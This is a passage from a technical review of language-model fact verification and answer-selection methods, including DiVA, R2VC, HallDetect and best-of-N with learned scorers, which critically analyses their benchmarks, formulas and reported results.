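The scores are harder to compare across questions. In a question about the Roman god of the underworld, DiVA gave the second-best answer 0.46, higher than its score for the correct bridge. Training compares each answer only with other answers to the same question, so a single cutoff between right and wrong may not work for all questions.

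The generative model also does part of the judging during the compression step, where it is prompted to finish with a verdict of correct, incorrect or intermediate. Huang and colleagues describe the compressed record as containing only facts and reasoning, and their examples have no verdict line, but the reasoning can still reveal the verdict. In the underworld example, the model reasons that the answer "Hades" is incorrect because Hades is the Greek god, which leaves the scorer little to decide.

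### Training without absolute scores

Giving an answer a score of, say, 0.7 requires a scale that annotators can apply consistently, and no such scale exists for factual accuracy. Deciding which of two answers is more accurate is easier. Huang and colleagues therefore built pairs from the training questions of two datasets, Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA:

1. Language models write several different answers to each question.
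2. A stronger model compares each answer with the reference answer and labels its quality.
3. A program draws pairs at random, each with a better and a worse answer.
4. The stronger model checks that the order of each pair is right.
5. DiVA's generative part searches for evidence and writes a compressed record for both answers.

The scorer learns from these pairs through the margin ranking loss, with a margin of 0.1.

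### FGVeriBench

To test graded scoring, Huang and colleagues built FGVeriBench, a benchmark of 1,679 questions from six question-answering datasets. NQ, TriviaQA and PopQA supply 940 general questions. HotpotQA, Musique and 2Wiki supply 739 multi-hop questions. Like the question about the bridge, these require finding one fact to look up the next.

Every question has a single clear answer and comes with three candidate answers written by language models. A commercial model sorted a larger pool of candidates into correct, intermediate and incorrect, and a program drew one of each. A language model and three graduate students then checked the order, and Huang and colleagues discarded any question where at least two students thought the order was wrong.

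The students' agreement rate with one another was 64.8%. If that figure counts pairs of students, it is not far above the 50% that two people would reach by tossing coins. Discarding the worst questions helps, but the remaining labels still depend a good deal on the commercial model's output.

The middle category is probably the main source of disagreement. "Venice" is a correct step on the way to the bridge, so its second-place ranking makes sense. In another example, the second-best answer is a refusal, citing a lack of information about a woman called Alice Delamar. Most people would prefer a refusal to a wrong answer, but a refusal contains no factual error to grade by severity. *FactLens* (2025), an earlier benchmark that also uses the term "fine-grained verification", has a more clearly defined task, which is to break complex claims into sub-claims and check each one.

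### DiVA against its rivals

The table gives Kendall's tau, multiplied by 100, for the systems built on Qwen2.5-7B and for two outside methods. FActScore (2023) splits a text into atomic facts and has a language model check each one against retrieved passages. The model used here was GPT-4, also from 2023.

| Checker | General questions | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| DiVA | 85.6 | 74.6 |
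| DiVA without compression | 79.0 | 58.1 |
| Judge with the same search, ranking the answers | 74.1 | 54.3 |
| Judge with the same search, marking each answer out of 10 | 73.9 | 54.6 |
| FActScore with GPT-4 | 67.4 | 62.3 |
| MiniCheck, 7B | 64.6 | 50.5 |
| Judge without search | 60.8 | 38.3 |
| Scorer without search | 60.4 | 43.3 |

A tau of 0.856 means DiVA put about 93% of the pairs of answers in the right order, compared with 87% for the judge that ranked answers after the same search. On multi-hop questions, DiVA ordered 87% of pairs correctly and the ranking judge 77%. With Qwen3-4B, DiVA scored 82.9 and 74.5, and the ranking judge scored 74.8 and 58.6.

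Some of the rivals' figures look like copying errors. On TriviaQA and PopQA, the judge that marks out of 10 has the same results with Qwen3-4B as with Qwen2.5-7B, to two decimal places and on both measures. Two different models would hardly ever match so closely. This judge may be a stronger rival with the 4B model than the duplicated figures suggest, because on NQ, where it has a separate figure for that model, it put the best answer first slightly more often than DiVA did (86.2% against 85.2%). The smaller MiniCheck also has the same Precision@1, 56.99%, on PopQA and HotpotQA. The HotpotQA figure is probably the copy, because no whole number of correct answers out of the 287 HotpotQA questions gives 56.99%. The ranking judge's results show no such duplicates, so DiVA's lead over it is unaffected.

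### What the search contributes

Evidence made more difference than anything else Huang and colleagues varied. Averaged over the six datasets, the 7B scorer had a tau of 51.9 without search. DiVA reached 74.3 with only the old copy of Wikipedia, 79.5 with only Google, and 80.1 with both. A builder who can use only one source therefore loses little by choosing web search, at least for questions of this kind.

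Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4 assess how many of the three candidate answers the search results were relevant to. DiVA's accuracy rose with that number and dropped sharply when the results were relevant to none. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because obscure questions are hard both to search for and to judge.

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested the same claims against different collections of evidence. Their checker is a 9-billion-parameter judge with no scorer, but it also has to find the right text. The 293 claims came from FEVER, its harder successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence from the web. The judge first searched small collections containing only the annotators' evidence, then the full collections, which for FEVER meant about 21 million Wikipedia passages. With one search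 per claim, accuracy fell by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC.

On the Wikipedia claims, failure to find the evidence explains very little of this drop. Of the 66 FEVER claims that had evidence, the judge got 57 right when it searched the small collection and 56 when it searched the full one. It got worse on the 34 claims that Wikipedia doesn't settle, falling from 24 right to 6. The small collection often had nothing on the subject of these claims, so the judge answered "not enough information". In the full collection, it found pages on the subject and wrongly treated them as supporting or refuting the claim.

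A scorer could make the same mistake, but FGVeriBench would not reveal it, because every question has a known answer and one of the three candidates is always correct. It is still unknown how DiVA scores a claim when its search finds only related text. This matters for checking the output of language models, which often includes claims that no source confirms or refutes.

Pavlíček and colleagues also tested whether repeated searching improves results enough to justify the extra model calls. In the full collections, an agent that chose its own searches made between 8 and 11 model calls per claim, compared with about one for a single search. The agent scored 4 points higher on FEVER, 6 higher on AVeriTeC and 5 lower on FEVER 2.0, but all these differences could be due to chance. It also showed no clear gain on another 714 Wikipedia claims. Repeated searching should help more with multi-hop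 questions, where the system can't search for the bridge until it knows the city. For simple claims, one search followed by a scorer may do just as well as DiVA's loop.

### Training or architecture

DiVA's lead over the ranking judge could come from the scoring head, the training or the compressed records, because only DiVA had them.

The effect of compression is the easiest to separate. Without it, DiVA's scorer reads the same raw search record as the judge, and the 7B version's lead shrinks from 11.4 points to 4.9 on general questions and from 20.3 to 3.7 on multi-hop ones. Most of the 7B version's lead therefore depends on an extra generative step that the judge didn't get. The 4B version keeps most of its lead without compression (6.8 of 8.2 points on general questions and 12.4 of 15.9 on multi-hop ones). It is unclear why the two differ so much, but the 7B version may have lost more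 evidence to the 1,024-token limit on the scorer's input in training, which several rounds of search can easily exceed.

A test of model size also suggests that the generative part needs a larger model than the scorer does. Huang and colleagues first shrank both parts of DiVA, but the small models searched too poorly to give the scorer useful information. When they kept the 7B searcher and varied only the scorer's size, DiVA's results barely changed. Even with a smaller scorer, it beat a 14B searching judge from the same Qwen2.5 family. Scoring seems to be easy once a compressed record contains the facts and a line of reasoning.

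The effect of the scorer's training is harder to separate from the effect of its scoring head. The scorer was trained on pairs labeled by much the same process as FGVeriBench, while the judges got only a prompt. The scorer could therefore learn where to rank a refusal, for example, which the judges had to infer without that training.

Familiarity with the labels can't fully explain DiVA's lead, though. DiVA also led when Huang and colleagues reduced the test to correct and incorrect answers, and its lead over the judge was about as large on the four datasets it had not trained on (9 to 25 points, for the 7B version) as on the two it had (11 and 17).

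Training a scorer without evidence brought almost no improvement. Without search, the trained 7B scorer averaged 51.9 over the six datasets, against 49.6 for the untrained judge, and the 4B scorer did worse than its judge, 46.9 against 50.6. So the scorer in DiVA probably did learn to use the evidence, and not just to recognise answers that sound right. This comparison doesn't test whether it needed a scoring head to learn this.

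A fairly simple experiment would show whether DiVA's lead comes from its training or its scoring head. It would train the same base model on the same pairs and compressed records, but as a judge whose score comes from the probability it gives to the word "correct". If this judge matched DiVA, the training would explain the lead, and if it fell well short, the head would. The judge would probably come close, since such a readout is mathematically almost the same as a head. Training a judge that searches is feasible, as *EAVer* and *From Verdict to Process* (2026) show. The latter uses reinforcement learning to train the questions, the search and the verdict together.

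The same experiment should include a recent frontier model with a search tool, because DiVA's strongest commercial baseline was the 2023 version of GPT-4, used within FActScore. No outside group seems to have tested DiVA yet.

One independent reason to think a separate scorer could help is that judges sometimes write a verdict that contradicts their own reasoning. In an example from Pavlíček and colleagues, the claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge found the right sentence and concluded in its reasoning that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" as its verdict. When the researchers gave ten judges identical evidence, eight made this kind of mistake, 27 times in total. In 19 of those cases, the judge's assessment of the passages pointed to the right answer. A scorer that reads the assessment and ignores the stated verdict could recover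 such cases, but 27 is only about 1% of the verdicts, far too few to account for DiVA's lead.

### Long texts and choosing among answers

Huang and colleagues also tested DiVA on long responses, with three responses per question. They split each response into atomic claims, scored each claim with DiVA, and compared the resulting ranking with human annotations.

| Checker | Precision@1 | Kendall's tau × 100 |
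|---|---|---|
| DiVA, Qwen3-4B | 65.4 | 47.6 |
| FActScore with GPT-4 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Searching judge, Qwen3-4B | 60.5 | 41.4 |
| DiVA, Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8 | 38.4 |
| Searching judge, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.3 | 25.8 |

The 7B version of DiVA trails FActScore here, but the 4B version leads by 2.6 points of tau. Changing the base model helped more than adding the scorer. Moving from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-4B improved the judge by 15.6 points, while replacing the judge with DiVA added 12.5 points for the older model and 6.2 for the newer one. If this pattern continues, a scorer may add less as judges improve.

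In a further test, two 8-billion-parameter Llama models each wrote 16 answers to a question, and DiVA kept the one it rated highest from each set (best-of-16). The score was the word overlap between the chosen answer and the reference. Selection by DiVA raised the score by 0.6 to 8.4 points, typically about 3. The largest gain was on Bamboogle, where the 7B version of DiVA raised Llama 3 from 15.0 to 23.4. On NQ, the same version raised it only from 23.8 to 24.4, while FActScore with GPT-4 reached 25.8. DiVA beat FActScore in the other comparisons, sometimes by only a few tenths of a point.

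### Splitting first and scoring afterwards

When a document already supplies the evidence, the generative model can split the text being checked into claims for the scorer instead of searching. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* describes a system called HallDetect that works this way. A model with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compressed to run on a home graphics card, copies up to ten claims out of a response. The scorer is DeBERTa, an encoder with 435 million parameters trained on ordinary NLI data.

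HallDetect cuts the source document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives at most 31 overlapping windows. The scorer compares each claim with every window and estimates the probability that the window entails or contradicts the claim:

claim score = highest entailment probability − highest contradiction probability

The paper illustrates this with a news article in which a mayor speaks in favour of extending a rail line. For the claim that the mayor opposed it, the highest entailment probability is 0.18 and the highest contradiction probability is 0.86, so the score is −0.68. HallDetect flags the whole response if any claim scores zero or below. If all the scores are positive, it takes their geometric mean and flags the response when the mean is 0.5 or lower. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 0.43, so the one weakly supported claim gets the response flagged, although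 the ordinary average is 0.63.

On a set of news summaries, HallDetect had an F1 for hallucinated summaries of 0.73 to 0.77, depending on which model split the text. The same models did much worse when used as judges that reason in writing, with an F1 of 0.59 for Gemma 2 and 0.32 for Llama 3.1. The scorer alone, given the whole document and summary at once, got 0.64 and missed almost half of the hallucinated summaries. Splitting both the summary and the document raised recall to at least 96%, though the paper's results don't show how much each split contributed.

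These numbers are less impressive than they look. HallDetect flags so much that only 58% to 64% of its flags were right. If half of the summaries contained hallucinations, a checker that flagged every summary would get an F1 of 0.67. On dialogue summaries, the best F1 was 0.36, with nearly four out of five flags wrong. On medical questions, with Mistral 7B as the splitter, HallDetect scored 0.46, while a simple measure of similarity between the source and the response scored 0.60. The rival judges were small models from 2024 at reduced precision. The paper doesn't compare HallDetect with MiniCheck, which needs no splitting, and lists that comparison as the most important next experiment.

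A scorer that wasn't trained for the task can also do much worse than a judge of the size HallDetect uses. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C (2026) tested a smaller DeBERTa and three judges on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims, without training any of them for the task. All four models received the same five retrieved sentences for each claim. The DeBERTa scorer had a macro F1 of 0.32, compared with 0.79 for Qwen3 8B, 0.72 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.64 for Mistral 7B.

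Much of that gap comes from how they combined the scorer's outputs. They ignored the neutral probability and rescaled entailment and contradiction to add up to 1. A claim then counts as "not enough evidence" only if its entailment share lies between 0.48 and 0.52. If the sentences are almost entirely neutral, with total entailment and contradiction scores of 0.02 and 0.01, the entailment share is 0.67 and the claim is labelled as supported. Half of the test claims lacked enough evidence, and this rule gave the scorer almost no chance of getting them right. They chose the 0.52 threshold on a sample with no such claims, which hid the problem. HallDetect's subtraction avoids it because a neutral claim ends up near zero. The judges also received all five sentences together, while the scorer received them one at a time.

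Splitting a sentence into claims can introduce errors. For example, a model may split a sentence about Albert Einstein publishing special relativity in 1905 and receiving the Nobel Prize in 1921 so that the second claim reads "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921". A scorer can't check that claim without knowing who "he" is. Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, detect such cases with fixed rules and put the name back. They also warn against simply asking the model to repair its own list, since it can create new compound claims while fixing old ones. The HallDetect paper names lost references of this kind as the main weakness of its pipeline.

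Training labels can also be wrong. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), an entry in a contest on checking numerical claims, uses a 3-billion-parameter model to split each claim into at most two parts, then averages the scores of the parts and the original claim. In training, each part gets the whole claim's verdict as its label. If one wrong number makes a claim false, the scorer is also trained to mark the correct part as false.

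One remedy is to train the splitter for the checker it is paired with. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) does this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and Tran and colleagues report a gain of up to 6.24 points of macro F1. The method scores a whole response by the harmonic mean of its parts' scores, which, like HallDetect's geometric mean, gives the weakest part extra influence.

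Splitting does make a scorer's output easier to inspect. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) objects that a score alone provides no evidence to audit. HallDetect can show which claim failed and which passage contradicts it. DiVA's compressed record provides similar evidence, but the score may not follow from the reasoning in it.

Most systems that split or search first leave the verdict to a generative model. *HALoGEN* (2025) gives each fact from a summary to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as a yes-or-no question, and SAFE, as *DeepFact* (2026) describes it, judges each fact from Google snippets. A generative model can also produce graded scores by itself. *FineVerify* (2026) splits the question instead of the answer. The model checks a candidate answer against each sub-question, and the average of these judgments is the candidate's score. An answer that fully meets three of four conditions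 and fails the fourth would get 0.75. FineVerify needs no training, and choosing the highest-scoring candidate improved accuracy on all four search benchmarks in the paper with both models tested. Huang and colleagues compared DiVA with FActScore using GPT-4, which splits the answer, but not with a method that splits the question.

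## A scoring model chooses among verdicts or answers the generative model proposes

A generative model that checks the same claim sixteen times, with some randomness in its choice of words, may write "supported" eleven times and "refuted" five times. Self-consistency picks the most common verdict, "supported". Best-of-N uses a scorer to rate all sixteen attempts and keeps the highest-rated one, which may be one of the five "refuted" attempts.

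Both methods can only choose from what the model wrote. A scorer helps when the right verdict is present but in the minority, and hurts when it overrules a correct majority. DiVA's scorer chose among sixteen answers to a question, and R2VC (2026) applies the same idea to verdicts on claims.

### How R2VC reaches a verdict

Dixit and Pandey built R2VC around an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 called Nemotron. They fine-tuned it on VitaminC, a dataset with about 318,000 training claims, each paired with a sentence from Wikipedia. Many of the sentences come in nearly identical pairs, one supporting the claim and the other refuting it. They then trained the model on pairs of good and bad responses so that it would prefer correct verdicts with relevant citations. The finished system checks a claim in five steps:

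1. Two search methods each return 200 Wikipedia paragraphs. One matches words and the other compares numerical representations of meaning. R2VC rescales both sets of relevance scores to run from 0 to 1, takes a weighted average and keeps the top 24 paragraphs.
2. The 8B model writes 16 candidate verdicts. For each one it reads a random 16 of the 24 paragraphs, with a different setting for randomness, and writes "true", "false" or "uncertain" followed by a one-sentence reason with citations.
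3. An NLI scorer, a version of the DeBERTa encoder, compares the claim with each paragraph that the candidate drew on. A fixed formula turns the results into a score for the candidate.
4. A calibrator estimates the probability that the candidate's verdict is right. It is a logistic regression on seven features, including the score, the average log probability of the candidate's words and the share of the 16 candidates that reached the same verdict.
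5. R2VC keeps the candidate with the highest estimate. If the estimate is below 0.60 or the score is below 0.55, it abstains and answers "uncertain".

R2VC already combines a vote with a score, because its calibrator uses the share of candidates that agree. Dixit and Pandey fitted the calibrator on 10,000 VitaminC claims they had set aside for this.

### The score formula and refuted claims

The formula for a candidate's score has six terms:

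score = 0.6 × entailment + 0.2 × coverage − 0.3 × excess contradiction + 0.1 × consistency + 0.1 × alignment − 0.1 × (1 − similarity)

Entailment is the highest probability that any one of the candidate's paragraphs entails the claim. Coverage is the average of the six highest such probabilities. Excess contradiction is the highest contradiction probability minus the entailment term, or zero if the result is negative. Consistency is 1 when the candidate's verdict matches the one the NLI probabilities imply. Alignment measures whether the candidate cites the paragraphs with the highest entailment probabilities, and similarity compares the words and numbers in the claim with those in the paragraphs.

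Suppose that R2VC checks two claims, that Christopher Nolan directed *Inception* and that Steven Spielberg did. It finds good evidence for both, and the candidates correctly answer "true" and "false". With invented but plausible probabilities, each term contributes the following:

| Term | Nolan (supported) | Spielberg (refuted) |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.570 | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.030 |
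| Coverage | 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.140 | 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 |
| Excess contradiction | 0 | −0.3 × 0.90 = −0.270 |
| Consistency | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Alignment | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Similarity | −0.1 × 0.1 = −0.010 | −0.1 × 0.1 = −0.010 |
| Score | 0.90 | −0.05 |

The supported claim easily passes the threshold of 0.55. The refuted claim falls far short, so R2VC would answer "uncertain", even though the evidence is clear, the verdict is right and the alignment term has its highest possible value. With this formula, a claim can reach 0.55 only if some paragraph entails it with a probability of at least 0.44, and a good search will rarely find such a paragraph for a false claim.

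The formula can also rank an "uncertain" answer above a correct one. Each candidate reads 16 of the 24 paragraphs, so about a third of the candidates miss any given paragraph. If only one paragraph refutes the Spielberg claim, a candidate that missed it has no excess contradiction and can score about 0.22 for answering "uncertain", while the candidate that read it and answered correctly scores −0.05.

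The software must do something different from the printed formula. If a third of the test claims were refuted and R2VC missed them all, its accuracy couldn't exceed 67%, but Dixit and Pandey report 84.7%. Their pseudocode passes the candidate's verdict to the scorer, so the program may swap entailment and contradiction when the verdict is "false". With that change, the Spielberg claim could score as high as the Nolan claim. The paper doesn't describe this swap, though, and a checker built from the printed formula will hardly ever refute a claim.

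### R2VC's results on FEVER

The table gives accuracy on FEVER, where R2VC's "uncertain" counts as "not enough information".

| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| R2VC with Nemotron 8B | 84.7 |
| Nemotron 8B, one verdict per claim | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, without evidence | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, with retrieved evidence | 67.9 |
| R2VC with Qwen3-14B | 84.6 |
| Llama 2 70B, from an earlier paper | 86.4 |
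| GPT-4, from an earlier paper | 89.2 |

Dixit and Pandey's main comparison uses Qwen3-14B's score of 63.7%, and they conclude from it that the pipeline matters more than model size. An appendix shows that Qwen3-14B saw no evidence in that test. When given R2VC's search results, it scored 67.9%, still almost 17 points behind R2VC. But Qwen3-14B wrote one verdict per claim, while R2VC wrote sixteen, and Qwen3-14B had not been trained on VitaminC.

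The comparison with the two larger models, both from 2023, is even less controlled, because the earlier papers may have used different prompts, evidence and test claims. R2VC scored lower than both, so the paper reports no case of it beating a large GPT-4-class model.

R2VC's ten-point lead over its own 8B model is better evidence, because both used the same search results. The paper breaks down the gain in two ways. The first adds one part of the system at a time. Using 16 candidates raises accuracy from 74.5% to 76.2%, adding the scorer raises it to 77.5%, and adding the calibrator raises it to 84.7%. The second compares ways of choosing among the 16 candidates. A majority vote gets 78.1%, the scorer 80.3%, and the full system 84.7%.

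These two accounts differ on the size of each step, but in both the scorer adds only one or two points and the calibrator adds more. The paper's abstract reports a larger effect for the scorer, with accuracy dropping to 76.2% without it. But that result matches, on every measure, the row for a system that lacks both the scorer and the calibrator, so it can't show the effect of the scorer alone.

A calibrator usually adjusts only the confidence figure, but here it can also improve accuracy because it chooses among the candidates and changes doubtful verdicts to "uncertain". That answer is correct for every FEVER claim that Wikipedia doesn't settle, but it would always be an error on a test where every claim is either supported or refuted.

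The paper's "NLI-only" row should show how well the small scorer does without the generative model. This comparison is important because the scorer alone would use a tiny fraction of R2VC's compute. But all eight figures in the row are identical to those for the 8B model with retrieved evidence and one verdict per claim. Either the label is wrong or someone copied the numbers, so it remains unknown whether R2VC needs its generative model.

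Other figures are hard to trust. R2VC's accuracy on VitaminC is 99.8% in one table and 97.5% in another. Six appendix tables, including the only test of the score formula's weights, contain placeholder values according to their captions.

On an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, R2VC took 20.3 seconds per claim with sixteen candidates and 1.5 seconds with one. Writing each candidate took about 1.26 seconds and scoring it took 0.025 seconds, so scoring added only 2% to the time. Accuracy was 78.1% with one candidate, 80.3% with four, 79.7% with eight and 84.7% with sixteen. Such a large gain between eight and sixteen candidates is unusual, so it would be worth repeating the test before deciding to use sixteen.

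A better generative model helped more reliably. With Falcon-H1R-7B, a model trained to reason, R2VC reached 88.3% accuracy, close to GPT-4's figure. It reached 86.6% with the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B and 83.4% with the ordinary one. Better candidates thus raised accuracy more than a larger model did. Moving from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-14B, which is nearly twice the size, added only 1.2 points.

### What goes wrong in R2VC

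Dixit and Pandey read 250 of R2VC's errors and sorted them by cause. Search failures were the largest group, and in most of them R2VC had found a page about a different person or thing with a similar name. Errors of calibration and abstention were the second largest group, such as answering "uncertain" when the candidate's verdict was right. In other cases, the scorer confused entailment with contradiction and so picked the wrong candidate. It was less common for the generative model to misread good evidence.

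R2VC was most overconfident when the search had failed, which is a weakness of the whole arrangement. If the search returns a page about the wrong John Smith, all 16 candidates are based on that page and may well agree with one another. The scorer then finds that the page does entail or contradict the claim. The vote and the score both look strong, and nothing later in the system can correct the mistake.

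Most of the errors were supported or refuted claims that R2VC labeled "uncertain". It less often called a true claim false or a false claim true. For a checker that passes doubtful claims to a person, an unnecessary "uncertain" does less harm than confidently giving the opposite verdict.

The sample doesn't show how common each kind of error is overall, because Dixit and Pandey drew errors from every level of confidence and every range of scores, which over-represents the rare ones. They give no percentages in the text. In another of their tests, giving R2VC the correct Wikipedia pages raised accuracy only from 84.7% to 86.8%, which suggests that search matters less on FEVER than the error analysis implies.

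Search mattered much more on HoVer, a dataset whose claims need evidence from several pages. R2VC's accuracy on HoVer was 61.4% when it searched for the pages itself and 73.3% when it was given the correct ones. The scorer reads one paragraph at a time, so it is badly suited to such claims even when the evidence is complete.

### Choosing among verdicts on numerical claims

*Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham, V and colleagues, 2025) tested best-of-N on QuanTemp, a dataset of claims people had made in public about quantities and dates, which professional fact-checkers had labelled true, false or conflicting. For each claim, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model read three retrieved snippets and wrote ten explanations, each with a verdict. A 3-billion-parameter scorer then picked one.

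The scorer was trained on explanations generated for QuanTemp's 9,935 training claims, each labelled 1 if its verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. It reads the claim, the explanation and the verdict, but not the evidence snippets. R2VC's NLI scorer reads the evidence but not the reasoning. A scorer that reads the explanation without the evidence can detect a bad argument, but it cannot detect when the explanation misquotes its source.

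These are the macro F1 scores on the 2,495 test claims, with two different models writing the explanations:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 44.8 | 47.3 |
| Vote among ten | 46.2 | 45.1 |
| Scorer picks one of ten | 53.2 | 49.2 |
| Perfect choice from the ten | 72.9 | 66.0 |

With Llama, the scorer beat the vote by seven points. For example, one test claim was that the 1956 Republican Party platform supported equal pay, the minimum wage, asylum for refugees and protections for unions. The evidence supported this, but one snippet quoted the party's 1928 platform, and nine of the ten explanations treated the difference in dates as a conflict. A vote therefore returned "conflicting", while the scorer gave its highest rating to the one explanation that answered "true".

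These errors are common. Chungkham and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to look for them in a sample of 100 claims, and two people corrected its findings. In about 34 cases, the model misread a detail of the evidence and so abandoned or missed a sound line of reasoning. In one, it treated a figure in Kenyan shillings as conflicting with the same amount in dollars.

The last row of the table also shows how similar the ten explanations are. If a model guessed at random among three verdicts, at least one of ten guesses would be right 98% of the time. Llama's ten attempts contain the right verdict much less often, because they tend to repeat the same mistake. More attempts still helped. In a variant that used a single attempt for claims it classed as simple, macro F1 rose from 50.6 with three attempts to 53.9 with ten.

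The scorer learned from nearly 10,000 expert verdicts, while the vote and the single verdict used only a few worked examples in the prompt. Part of its advantage may come from having learned which verdicts are common. With GPT-4o-mini, the scorer raised the F1 for false claims from 63.1 to 74.8 but lowered it for true claims from 40.7 to 26.3. More than half of the test claims are false, so favouring "false" helps on this dataset but wouldn't where false claims are less common. But with Llama, the scorer raised the F1 for all three classes. It also beat the vote by about four points with either model on 200 claims from a second dataset that it hadn't trained on.

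*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) has since made this arrangement a contest, in which entrants train a scorer to rank a language model's explanations and take the verdict from the top ones. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, one of the entries, compares scorers of very different sizes on the English claims, using the average of macro F1 and of recall among the top five explanations. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.9, a 1-billion-parameter model 41.4, and ModernBERT-large, a much smaller encoder, 40.8.

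The entry's simplest scorer had no neural network. It counted words, fragments of words and matching numbers, and it reached 40.5, with a macro F1 of 58.8 against 59.0 for the 7B scorer. It was another mixture of scoring and voting, because it added up the five highest scores for each verdict and gave a small bonus for each explanation that contributed. Its F1 on conflicting claims was 18.0, against 12.7 for the 7B scorer, perhaps because support for that verdict tends to be spread over several explanations.

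Such a close result probably means that none of these scorers learned to follow the reasoning, though it could also mean that choosing among explanations is easy enough for a tiny model. According to the paper, the 7B scorer's input is only the claim and the proposed verdict. If that is accurate, the scorer learned which verdicts suit which kinds of claim, and two explanations with the same verdict for the same claim would always get the same score.

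### Adding a vote to the scorer

The scorer beat the vote on numerical claims, but the vote usually does better in mathematics. Montgomery and colleagues studied this in October 2025 with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that wrote many solutions to each problem. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer on correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems, using the Bradley-Terry loss. The scorer reads only the final solution, because also reading the model's long private reasoning made it less accurate.

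As N grows, best-of-N becomes more vulnerable to a wrong solution with a high score. Suppose that one wrong solution in a hundred is so convincing that the scorer rates it above every correct one. The chance of getting at least one of these is about 4% with four wrong solutions and 28% with 32. Best-of-N keeps only the highest-scoring solution, so one of these is enough to make its answer wrong. A vote isn't affected by one such solution, but it fails whenever the most common answer is wrong.

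Montgomery and colleagues tested two ways of combining the scorer with the vote:

- Weighted self-consistency adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total.
- Pessimistic verification takes the average score for each answer and subtracts a penalty that is larger for answers with few solutions.

With N solutions in total, of which n reach a particular answer, the pessimistic value of that answer is:

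average score − α × ln N / (n + 1)

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. At zero, only the average score matters, and at very high values the method becomes a plain vote. Montgomery and colleagues used 0.5.

Suppose a model writes ten solutions. Six reach answer A and score 0.4 each, three reach answer B and score 0.9 each, and one reaches answer C and scores 0.95.

| Answer | Votes | Highest score | Total score | Pessimistic value |
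|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 0.24 |
| B | 3 | 0.90 | 2.70 | 0.61 |
| C | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.37 |

A vote picks A, best-of-N picks C, and both combined methods pick B, which has strong scores from several solutions.

The next table gives the percentage of problems solved with 32 solutions per problem. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, LiveBench Math is a broader set of mathematics problems, and GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

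| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Scorer alone | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Vote alone | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Weighted self-consistency | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

On AIME 2025, the scorer alone did nearly six points worse than the vote, yet adding it to the vote gained 2.5 points. The combined methods came out ahead on all four tests, and that consistency is more persuasive than any one of the gaps. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so 2.5 points is less than one problem. The paper's margins of error, about half a point, come from redrawing solutions to the same problems, so they don't show how the result would vary on new ones.

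### The comparison at equal compute

Writing 32 solutions to an AIME problem took about 2.0 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, and scoring them took 2% as many. One round of checking by the rival judge, Heimdall, took about 76 times as many operations as scoring them, or one and a half times as many as writing them. Heimdall's verdicts also went through pessimistic verification, so both systems benefited from a vote.

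The hybrid uses about 6.4 × 10¹⁴ operations to write and score one solution. The Heimdall system uses about 2.6 × 10¹⁵, four times as many, to write one and check it twice. With 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, the level at which the Heimdall system overtook the hybrid, the hybrid could write and score about 34 solutions, while the Heimdall system could write and check eight or nine.

Below this threshold, the Heimdall system has so few solutions that the correct answer is often missing or appears only once. Above it, the hybrid probably still fails on problems where a wrong answer is both common and scored highly, so checking solutions more carefully helps more than generating more of them.

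The threshold depends on how many times the judge checks each solution. When Heimdall checked each one once, it never outperformed the hybrid, even with 128 solutions. The hybrid's lead also shrank as the budget grew, from 6.1 points at 5 × 10¹⁵ operations to 2.5 points at 10¹⁶.

The difference was larger in time than in computation because a model must write words one at a time but can read many at once. On a single H100, writing 32 solutions took 24 minutes and scoring them took 1.7 seconds. Heimdall took 57 minutes to do two rounds of checking. The hybrid did better for budgets of up to 22.5 minutes per problem.

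The paper's headline figure, a 15.3-point lead, comes from the lower end of this range, at 13.8 minutes. That is enough time for about two solutions with Heimdall's checks, or 17 with the scorer. Few people would use a judge this way, since having only two solutions leaves it little to choose between. At 15.7 minutes, enough for four solutions with checks, the lead fell to 2.8 points.

### A judge that writes out its reasoning

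In an earlier experiment in mathematics, the judge did better. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters to check solutions in three ways. One version had a scoring head. Another answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the solution was correct, and the probability of "Yes" was its score. The third wrote out its reasoning before answering, did this 32 times for each solution, and averaged the probabilities of "Yes".

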